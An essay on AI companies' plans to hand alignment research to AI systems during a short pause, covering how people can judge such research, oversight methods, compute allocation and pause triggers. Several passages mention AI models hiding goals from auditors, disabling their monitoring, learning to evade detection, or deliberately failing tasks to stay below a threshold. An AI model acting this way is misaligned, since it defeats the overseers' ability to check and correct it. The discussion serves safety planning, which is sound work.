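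How well humans can judge AI safety research depends on the kind of research. In some work, including much capability research, success means that a number goes up. In what Carlsmith calls normal science, such as biology or physics, researchers argue over what a result means but can usually settle the matter with another experiment or a proof. Conceptual research, such as philosophy or long-range forecasting, can't be settled that way in time, so people can only think and argue about it. Carlsmith puts threat models, theories of agency and overall safety strategies in this group, and he considers humanity's record of judging conceptual research fairly weak.

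### His grounds for hope

Much alignment research resembles normal science. Researchers can train a model to hide a goal and see whether auditors find it, or change part of a network and observe how its behavior changes. They can repeat such experiments quickly, and they have far better access to a model than a neuroscientist has to a brain. So people have a decent chance of judging this work, and of automating it.

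Researchers could then use that automation to improve evaluation, by testing methods on questions whose answers they already know. Carlsmith suggests withholding recent results in string theory from an AI system's training data. Physicists from other specialties, who can't judge string theory well, would use the system to try to reproduce the results. Researchers could compare ways of working with the AI by how often each leads the physicists to the right answers. They could also plant subtle mistakes in philosophical arguments and see whether a method helps readers find them.

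A similar experiment tests whether AI systems trained on easy problems also do good work on harder ones. Suppose people can check physics problems at difficulty levels 1 and 2 but not 3. They train a model on level 1 and test it on level 2. If it does well, they have some evidence about how a model trained on both would do on level 3. If researchers gained confidence in such methods, they could apply them to conceptual research, which nobody can check directly.

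Commercial incentives may also help. AI companies want systems that can design products and find cures for diseases, which also takes judgment that is hard to score, so they will spend heavily on better evaluation. Carlsmith doubts that alignment can depend on this spending, because the solutions may arrive too late and an error in a product plan does less harm than an error in a safety assessment.

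Carlsmith and the institute's researchers disagree less than their papers' titles suggest. He accepts that a safety case for the first automated alignment researcher is partly conceptual, because someone has to combine different kinds of evidence into one judgment of risk. Like him, the institute's researchers recommend experiments on questions with known answers. They differ mainly over how much unaided judgment people will need before they have an AI researcher they can trust. Carlsmith is cautiously optimistic that people can manage the judgment required. His order of work seems sound, but the experiments can't test the last step, from questions with known answers to questions without them.

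Leike suggests practical ways to work around AI models' weak judgment. A company could have its models try many ideas, filter the results, and have other models repeat the most interesting experiments several times. This helps catch chance findings and careless mistakes, but not flaws shared by every repetition. If an experiment measures the wrong thing, ten repetitions will still agree with one another. Leike also notes that decisions requiring research taste take up only a small fraction of his colleagues' time, so automating the rest would still help a great deal. However, the value of all the other work depends on those few decisions.

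### Two remedies and what they depend on

Bowkis and colleagues conclude that AI systems will have to do hard fuzzy tasks well the first time, and that training them directly on human approval won't achieve this. They consider two alternatives.

One approach is generalization, training an agent on tasks people can judge and relying on the skill to carry over. For example, a company might want an agent to design experiments that reveal whether a model is honest. It could train the agent to predict the results of existing honesty tests, since people can check those predictions. The agent might learn a great deal about what drives a model's behavior. But if the existing tests measure only whether a model sounds honest, that is what the agent will learn to predict.

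Some people expect training on an ever wider range of checkable tasks to solve the problem. They point out that AI systems already write well, even though good writing is hard to define. Bowkis and colleagues reply that people judge writing fairly reliably, so developers can train for it directly. Success with writing is weak evidence about tasks on which human judgment misleads. To rely on such training, a company would need either a theory good enough to predict how training generalizes or a way to check performance on the real task. A company that could check the real task well would already have solved much of the original problem.

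The other remedy is scalable oversight, a group of methods that use AI to help people judge work they couldn't judge alone. Some methods break a large question into smaller ones. In debate, two AI systems argue opposite sides, and a person may be able to settle the dispute by checking the single point that decides it.

Some of the difficulty of a safety assessment remains after it is broken into parts. For example, experts could still disagree about how much an experiment on a small model with a planted fault reveals about the company's best system. The method helps if each part is easier to judge than the whole, but nobody knows how often this is true in alignment research. Carlsmith doubts that a large team of ordinary online workers could evaluate new string theory, however finely someone divided the question.

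Recombining the parts is harder still. Debate works best when a conclusion follows from a chain of steps, so that one false step refutes it. A safety assessment instead combines probabilities, and as in the ten-test example, the total can be wrong by a factor of thousands even when every part is right. Bowkis and colleagues think no existing method solves this problem satisfactorily.

Scalable oversight still looks like the better place to begin, because researchers can test it on known cases, and a company that relies on generalization needs some such check anyway. Bowkis and colleagues propose several experiments. A red team could have an AI system hide errors in a large collection of papers for a second team to find with AI help. Non-experts could judge questions that experts can already answer. Agents could try to predict events that depend on one another, which would directly test whether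 they can combine correlated evidence.

They also suggest having an agent replace a large body of research with a few new studies designed to capture its findings. A second agent would try to predict the original conclusions from the new studies alone, and its accuracy would show how much the new studies had preserved. People would then have only a few papers to check. But if the original research shared a flaw, new studies that captured it faithfully would preserve the flaw too.

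### What a deadline does to checking

Under Plan C, a company has two to nine months. Suppose it has 50 experts who can each carefully review one paper a week. In six months, they can review about 1,300 papers. If AI researchers write 10,000 papers in that time and the experts try to read them all, each paper gets about five hours instead of forty. Bowkis and colleagues expect this kind of pressure to make reviewers miss more problems.

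Reviewing a random sample is better for estimating how common errors are. If 1% of the 10,000 papers contained a serious error, a sample of 1,300 would include about 13 of the 100 flawed papers. The company would learn that it had a problem, provided its experts recognized the errors, but about 87 flawed papers would remain unread.

The experts could also choose the 100 papers that matter most to the safety assessment and spend 13 working weeks on each. That seems the best use of their time, since most of the 10,000 papers won't affect the decision. But if the experts need an AI system to choose the 100, they are relying on its judgment about which evidence is important, and that is one of the judgments they were trying to check.

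A cautious company can guard against overconfidence by giving AI research less weight. In the example of the ten tests, it might count ten passes as only two, which would leave a risk of 10% instead of 0.002%. But this also prevents the company from concluding that the system is safe, however much research its agents produce. With years to spare, it could look for better evidence, but in the last month of a six-month lead it would be under great pressure to decide that it had been too cautious.

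Correcting errors through argument and experiment also takes time. Eighteen years passed between Michelson and Morley's experiment and special relativity. Even if research went 30 times as fast, that would take more than seven months.

The executives who make the final decision probably can't check the research themselves. A commenter on Griffin's note compares them to the US Army officers who had to accept physicists' word that an atomic bomb wouldn't ignite the atmosphere. The officers could at least ask people who understood the whole calculation, but if AI systems did most of the alignment research in a few months, there might be no person who understood all of it.

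### Which safety work survives the deadline

Africa (2026) argues in *What Alignment Research Automation Should We Expect?* that alignment research is limited mainly by judgment. Researchers have to turn vague worries into precise questions and decide which are worth answering, and AI helps much less with this than with running experiments. His forecasts date from March 2026.

| Kind of work | Example | Africa's forecast |
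|---|---|---|
| Carrying out a specified task | Running a standard set of tests on a new model | Almost fully automated in 6 to 12 months |
| Open-ended technical work | Designing a new test for sycophancy | Experimental work possibly automated by mid-2027, theory later |
| Making a concern precise | Defining deceptive alignment well enough to test for it | Perhaps twice as fast with AI, with no large change within 18 months |
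| Strategic judgment | Deciding from mixed evidence how far to trust a model | Probably the last to be automated |

Africa says that three of the five research programs he has in mind still lack the right precise questions. An AI system can suggest 20 definitions of a problem, but people still have to recognize the one that captures what worries them. He admits that there is little numerical evidence on this kind of work and that much of his case rests on conversations with researchers. He also reviewed the paper by Bowkis and colleagues, so his agreement with them is not fully independent. By autumn 2026, though, agents could run hundreds of experiments but still made poor decisions about which ideas to pursue, much as he would have predicted.

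He names two developments that could quickly change the forecast. A new way to derive testable predictions from a definition would let researchers check the definition by experiment and make this work much easier to automate. AI might also be able to replace research taste with enough searching. A company planning a pause of a few months can't safely count on either.

Some safety work by AI agents should be trustworthy even when time is short. Agents can train known faults out of models, because people can build the tests beforehand and keep some of them hidden. They can look for weaknesses in a monitoring system, since anyone can rerun a successful attack, and they can write proofs that people or software can check. Experiments on oversight methods can also be done quickly if researchers already have questions with known answers.

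New theories of alignment are much less likely to survive scrutiny, because a theory that looks right after three months may need years of criticism to test. The overall safety assessment may need that long too, but the company must complete it before handoff. The company can leave out results that nobody has had time to examine, but it must still judge whether the rest are enough.

Evidence of danger is easier to trust than evidence of safety. If an AI researcher finds that the company's best model tries to disable its monitoring in some situation, people can repeat the experiment. One confirmed case is enough to show a problem, but a model that passes a thousand tests could still be dangerous, because the tests may all share a flaw. Carlsmith values automated alignment research partly for this reason. Even if it never produces a solution, it may produce evidence that persuades companies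 and governments to slow down.

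## Switching at the threshold or starting earlier

Some safety research needs years of criticism, and a company could start it well before a pause, with help from weaker AI systems. Plan C still puts the most effort at the end, and there are good arguments for doing so.

### The case for waiting

Some people say that most of the important safety work will happen at "crunch time," shortly before AI becomes superhuman, and that work done now is marginal. *Additive versus Multiplicative model of AI-assisted research* suggests that these people may lack ideas, but grants that their reasoning has some logic. As Carlsmith argues, a month of safety work yields more with stronger AI.

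Findings about later systems are also more likely to apply to the dangerous ones. A commenter on *Some thoughts on what would make me endorse an AGI lab* supposes that a safety method has a 25% chance of failing with each new generation of AI. At that rate, a method has a 42% chance of still working after three generations. Researchers could retest the method on each generation, but they would have to repair or replace it if it failed.

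Waiting may also make a pause easier to agree on. Evidence of danger should accumulate as systems improve, and a rule that applies only above some level of capability doesn't require anyone to give up what they are already doing.

Joshua Clymer, a researcher at Redwood Research, has written a plan of this kind for a responsible developer. The developer first scales up capability. Until AI substantially speeds up its research, the developer spends most of its safety effort on preparation, which includes getting ready to use AI for safety research. A company following this plan must do more than wait. But if it never makes the switch, much of the preparation is wasted, and its scaling has brought the danger closer.

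### What a month of lead buys

The options can be compared by how much of its lead a company would lose under each. Suppose a company uses 2% of its compute for safety, 50% for capability research and the rest for customers. Suppose also, as in earlier examples, that the pace of research grows with the square root of the compute used for it.

If the company moves 8 percentage points from capability research to safety for a year, capability research slows by about 8%, and the company loses one month of its lead. Safety research runs 2.2 times as fast, so the company completes about 15 more months of safety work, measured at the old pace, than it otherwise would have.

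Now suppose the developer waits until AI makes safety research four times as fast, then stops capability research for a month and gives that compute to safety. It also loses one month of lead. The safety team has 26 times its usual compute, which speeds it up by a further 5.1 times. In that month, the team completes about 20 months of work, 16 more than it would have otherwise.

| How the company spends its lead | Lead lost | Extra safety work per month of lead |
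|---|---|---|
| Safety share of 10% for a year, beforehand | 1 month | 15 months |
| Safety share of 50% for a year, beforehand | 9.6 months | 5 months |
| Full stop for a month, when AI makes safety work 4 times faster | 1 month | 16 months |
| Full stop for a month, when AI makes safety work 10 times faster | 1 month | 41 months |

A fourfold speedup therefore makes waiting only about as good as a modest early increase, while a tenfold speedup makes it much better. But the company gets the late benefit only if it switches. If there is an even chance that it won't, the last two figures fall to about 8 and 20. Going straight to 50% of compute a year early is a poor choice in this example, because each additional percentage point adds less safety work and slows capability progress more.

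These figures count months of research regardless of whether the results will be useful. Waiting looks better if early findings rarely apply to later systems, and worse if the late research comes too fast for anyone to check.

### Why stopping may get harder

Dickens (2026) argues in *Pausing AI at human level seems harder than pausing ASAP* that the switch will become less likely as AI improves. He defines human-level AI as systems that can do most jobs at least as well as skilled people. Such systems would be so valuable that investors and lobbyists would fight a pause harder than they would today. The systems would also change the economy so much that a plan made now might no longer fit.

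He also expects a pause to be harder to enforce. If AI can do the work of a team of PhDs, one person in a garage with the latest model might continue the research unnoticed. This worry is strongest if AI labor can replace experiments. If research still needs large amounts of compute, that person will make little progress, and inspectors can concentrate on data centers.

Dickens's argument about a company acting alone is directly relevant to Plan C. A company that pauses is certain to lose profits, while continuing only might cause a catastrophe, and another developer might cause one even if the company pauses. Dickens doesn't expect executives to weigh this rationally, because many pressures would push them toward believing they can safely continue. If experts' estimates of the chance of disaster ranged from 2% to 20%, for example, executives could choose 2% without lying.

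The pauses at OpenAI and Anthropic in 2026 are some evidence that companies will make some sacrifices. But these two companies' models had already broken into real computer systems, so nobody could dispute that something had gone wrong. A company at the handoff threshold might have only a worrying test result that its own researchers disagree about.

Dickens admits that public opinion could make a later pause easier. People already dislike AI, and if it takes their jobs, the political pressure to stop could outweigh the economic pressure to continue. He hopes this happens but doesn't want to wait for it. Supporters of an early pause also argue that governments would learn how to impose one and could do it again. But people who thought the first pause was unnecessary might organize against a second.

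*Alignment Bootstrapping Is Dangerous* (Dickens, 2025) makes a broader objection to the companies' plans. Dickens argues that a company relying on AI to solve alignment has admitted that it can't solve the problem itself, and is proposing to use an untried technique on a problem of unknown difficulty. This is a reason not to depend on the technique alone, and for any company that intends to use it to start testing it well before the deadline.

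### Whether companies that spend little now will spend more later

*Worlds where we solve AI alignment on purpose ...* (Dickens, 2026) estimates that capability research receives about 100 times as much investment as alignment research. AI companies already employ many human researchers and assign only a small fraction of them to alignment, so a skeptic can fairly ask why they would treat human-level AI researchers differently.

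A company can answer that present systems aren't dangerous enough to justify redirecting resources to safety, but human-level systems will be. This position is consistent, but competition will still be a reason to delay. If the nearest rival is a few months behind when the first human-level system arrives, the leader can say every month that it has to keep advancing capabilities. A company that wants others to believe it will switch could give safety a larger share of its compute and research labor now, when doing so sacrifices less.

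Some defenders of automated alignment reply that companies may not need to give alignment a larger share of their resources. If a company keeps giving alignment 5%, its alignment workforce will grow along with its AI labor. Suppose AI multiplies all research labor by 100, and both capabilities and alignment research then run ten times as fast. A company that would have reached a dangerous level of capability in five years would reach it in six months, but its alignment researchers would complete five years' worth of work in that time.

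A constant share preserves the existing balance between safety and capabilities. It is enough only if the company would have solved alignment in five years at the old pace. Even this assumes that both fields speed up equally, but some experiments and arguments take a fixed amount of time.

Safety research might gain more from extra labor than capability research would, since it generally needs less compute. Safety researchers might also find an alignment method that keeps working as systems improve, whereas capability researchers must keep searching for better algorithms. But capability research has clearer measures of success, and Anthropic has said it needs frontier systems for its safety research, which suggests that safety research will also need a lot of compute.

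The 5% could also go to the wrong problems. If a company pays for alignment only when misbehavior slows its capability work, it will stop agents from cheating on programming tasks but may never check whether they have hidden goals. A constant share might be enough, but nobody has shown that today's share would be enough even at today's pace. Defenders of this reply accept that a larger share would improve the odds.

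### Work that can't be left to the end

*“Endgame safety” for AGI* (Byrnes, 2023) discusses safety work done in the last moments before people build AI that could get irreversibly out of control, or even afterward. Byrnes considers some of this work unavoidable since, for instance, nobody can check such a system's source code for dangerous bugs until the code exists.

Byrnes objects to two conclusions that people draw from this. The first is that developers should hurry to the endgame so that the important work can begin. He compares this to having every alignment researcher hibernate for some years and then resume work, when it would be better if they worked during those years too. The second is that resources should move from today's research to the endgame because researchers will know more then. But they will also be in a severe rush, and some work takes years however many people do it.

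Conceptual research is his main example. Even when it succeeds, the ideas may take more years to spread, as evolution and plate tectonics did. Designing, building and debugging new tools also takes time, as does training people, and a company that hires very quickly has to accept less able candidates. Early safety findings can also influence which kind of AI developers build, whereas by the endgame it would be very hard for a safer design to catch up.

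Byrnes also warns that researchers might see a problem and still fail to solve it. They might catch a system deceiving them and "fix" it in a way that only makes it better at avoiding detection. Or they might realize that they need to start again with a different design but have no time.

AI labor weakens part of this argument. Byrnes was writing about people, and a company can copy an AI trained to do research but not a trained person. But AI labor does less to speed up a debate among people or the construction of a secure building.

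One commenter thought an earlier endgame might be better. He imagined three companies with the strongest models, one of them Anthropic, which he considered largely focused on safety. If the endgame began at once, about a third of automated research might be alignment research. Two years later, five more companies might have similar models and little interest in safety, which would reduce the share to an eighth. He treats all companies as equal and assumes that a safety-focused company would use nearly all its AI labor for safety. Neither assumption seems reliable, and he doesn't account for the two years of research lost by starting earlier.

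The notes to the interview *Ajeya Cotra on whether it’s crazy that every AI company’s safety plan ...* (Wiblin, 2026) list projects Cotra would start early, including stockpiles of protective equipment, vaccine factories and systems for detecting new diseases. She would also start familiarizing people with the idea of a US–China deal to slow AI, and help governments adopt AI so that regulators don't fall far behind AI companies.

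### What a company needs before it switches

Marius Hobbhahn runs Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for deception and other dangers. In *We should try to automate AI safety work asap* (2025), he accepts that AI will eventually do much of the safety work and concludes that companies should start automating it now. He thinks a period of three months to three years could largely determine how AI turns out, and that preparing for it would leave people more time to make decisions during it.

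He wants research pipelines that get better as soon as someone plugs in a new model, as AI programming tools do. Suppose a company wants its newest model to search for weaknesses in its safeguards. Before the model exists, the company can build the software for the search and write tests for whether the model underperforms on purpose, whether it is badly misaligned, and whether a weaker model can be trusted to monitor it. When the model arrives, the company runs the tests and, if the results are good enough, has the model start the search.

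Hobbhahn distinguishes this automation of established procedures from the automation of research itself, in which AI also comes up with the ideas. In 2025, he thought AI was ready for the first but was much more skeptical about the second. Anthropic's 2026 experiments on known faults went somewhat beyond established procedures, although people still supplied the measures of success. Hobbhahn expects later AI systems to make most of the preparatory work obsolete, but it would still be worth doing because it would let each generation help make the next one safer without months of delay.

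A company also needs an ordered list of projects. Hobbhahn suggests that in fields likely to automate well, researchers should spend much of their time writing detailed proposals for future AI systems to carry out. This approach suits experiments that can run in parallel better than research in which each step depends on the last. Some projects have to come before others. For example, if a model can tell when it is being tested, its results on alignment tests may mean little, so the company needs a way to detect or reduce that awareness before it relies on the tests.

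A developer has to reserve compute because every team will want it when AI becomes most useful. Hobbhahn asks which safety method could use a billion dollars' worth of compute and predictably make AI safer. To find out, he proposes funding small organizations that each automate one safety method. With $2.5 million, an organization would spend $1 million on staff, $1.1 million on compute for experiments and $400,000 on a final series of runs, each costing twice as much as the one before. If results improved steadily with spending, the funder would pay for larger runs. Otherwise the organization would close or try something else. A developer could use the same test to decide how to use its reserved compute.

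Some commenters on Hobbhahn's post worried that if AI speeds up alignment experiments but not theory, a company might let its systems start improving themselves without any well-founded reason to expect the result to be safe. This is a fair concern about which projects to put on the list, but not a reason to avoid preparing the list in advance.

### From 2% to 50% in a week

The commenter who discussed failures between generations also proposed switching in stages. He suggested that a company close to its criteria for pausing should raise safety's share above 10% and plan for the pause every day. During the pause, it should be able to give safety more than half of its compute and more than half of its capability researchers. He wrote that going straight from 2% to 50% would be chaotic and waste a lot of effort.

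Suppose a company with 1,000 researchers and 100,000 chips switches at the threshold. On Monday, it has 20 researchers working on safety with 2,000 chips. By Friday, it has assigned 500 researchers and 50,000 chips to safety.

| Week | What the company has to do | What it could have prepared |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Halt capability runs, reassign chips, and give 480 people access to safety code and data | Reserved chips and working accounts |
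| 2 | Find out whether its best model can be trusted with safety work | Tests written before the model existed |
| 3 | Choose among hundreds of proposals from people and AI | A ranked list and agreed measures of success |
| 4 | Start large experiments and repair the software that fails at this scale | Pipelines already tested on smaller runs |

At first, there is little safety work for most of the new chips. If the existing safety projects can use three times as many chips as before, they take 4,000 of the 48,000 new ones. The other 44,000 sit idle or run whatever projects the newcomers come up with. Product and capability teams will notice and ask for the chips back.

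The shortage of experienced people lasts longer. If each of the 480 newcomers needs ten hours of an expert's help in the first month, that comes to 4,800 hours. The 20 original safety researchers work about 3,200 hours a month in total, so they couldn't provide that much help even if they stopped all their own research. If the company had started at 10%, training 400 newcomers would have taken a quarter of the time of its 100 experienced researchers.

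At the end of the first month, the company has just started its first large experiments, and any that take two weeks won't finish until the second month. The first month is half of a two-month pause, or a ninth of a nine-month one. Judging by the speed of Anthropic's agents, a company with tested pipelines could have had new training methods for known faults within the first week.

The gradual schedule also has a drawback, since the company has to keep safety at 10% or more without knowing when the threshold will come. But in the calculation above, this early increase sacrifices little, and the research is useful even if the pause never happens.

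### Who decides, and when

A company that needs a month to switch has to begin at least a month before it wants to pause. It could set one trigger for the rise to 10% and another for the pause. The second might be an internal model that completes 80% of a fixed set of research tasks at least 80% of the time. The company would also have to check that the model wasn't deliberately failing tasks to stay below that threshold.

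*Some thoughts on what would make me endorse an AGI lab* proposes giving the decision to a board whose members understand the technology and own no shares in the company. The company would tell every new employee that it plans to pause one day and that their equity might then lose much of its value. Leaders would also keep publishing their current, nonbinding views on which capabilities would be dangerous. These measures would reduce the conflict of interest that Dickens describes, though a company could still rewrite its triggers, as Anthropic did with its promise to pause.

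Some readers doubted that any leading developer could make the change. One argued that such a company will have the strongest momentum toward building more powerful AI, and staff and contracts suited to doing so, so safety research would go better elsewhere. Another replied that the company's employees would know the newest models best, and that it would be unrealistic to expect them to stop working when the pause began. Both could be right, in which case the company should arrange beforehand for outside researchers to use its models and some of its reserved compute.

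A company also has to decide how a pause would end. *Misaligned Incentives in Pause Scenarios*, a post from summer 2026, records a conversation in which antra, a contributor at the research group Anima Labs, said that doing the science during a pause was unrealistic. Antra argued that developers would gain too much by defecting, secret work would be hard to detect, and politics would make a government pause virtually impossible to lift. AI systems, antra said, might also come to treat people as adversaries. The post's author, who had favored a pause, became more wary but still thought one could work if people settled the rules thoroughly in advance. Antra replied that politicians would discard such rules in a crisis.

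These objections are strongest against a pause imposed by governments for several years. A company pausing for a few months doesn't need a legislature's permission to resume, and its lead over competitors limits how long it can wait. Its managers could still resume too early, unless they have agreed beforehand what evidence would justify resuming.

Cotra wants developers to do the safety work for the next level of capability each time they reach a new one, and to coordinate to move through the levels more slowly. She prefers this to a single pause. A company following this approach would need a series of triggers for switching to safety work, and it would get to practice the switch while mistakes were still survivable.
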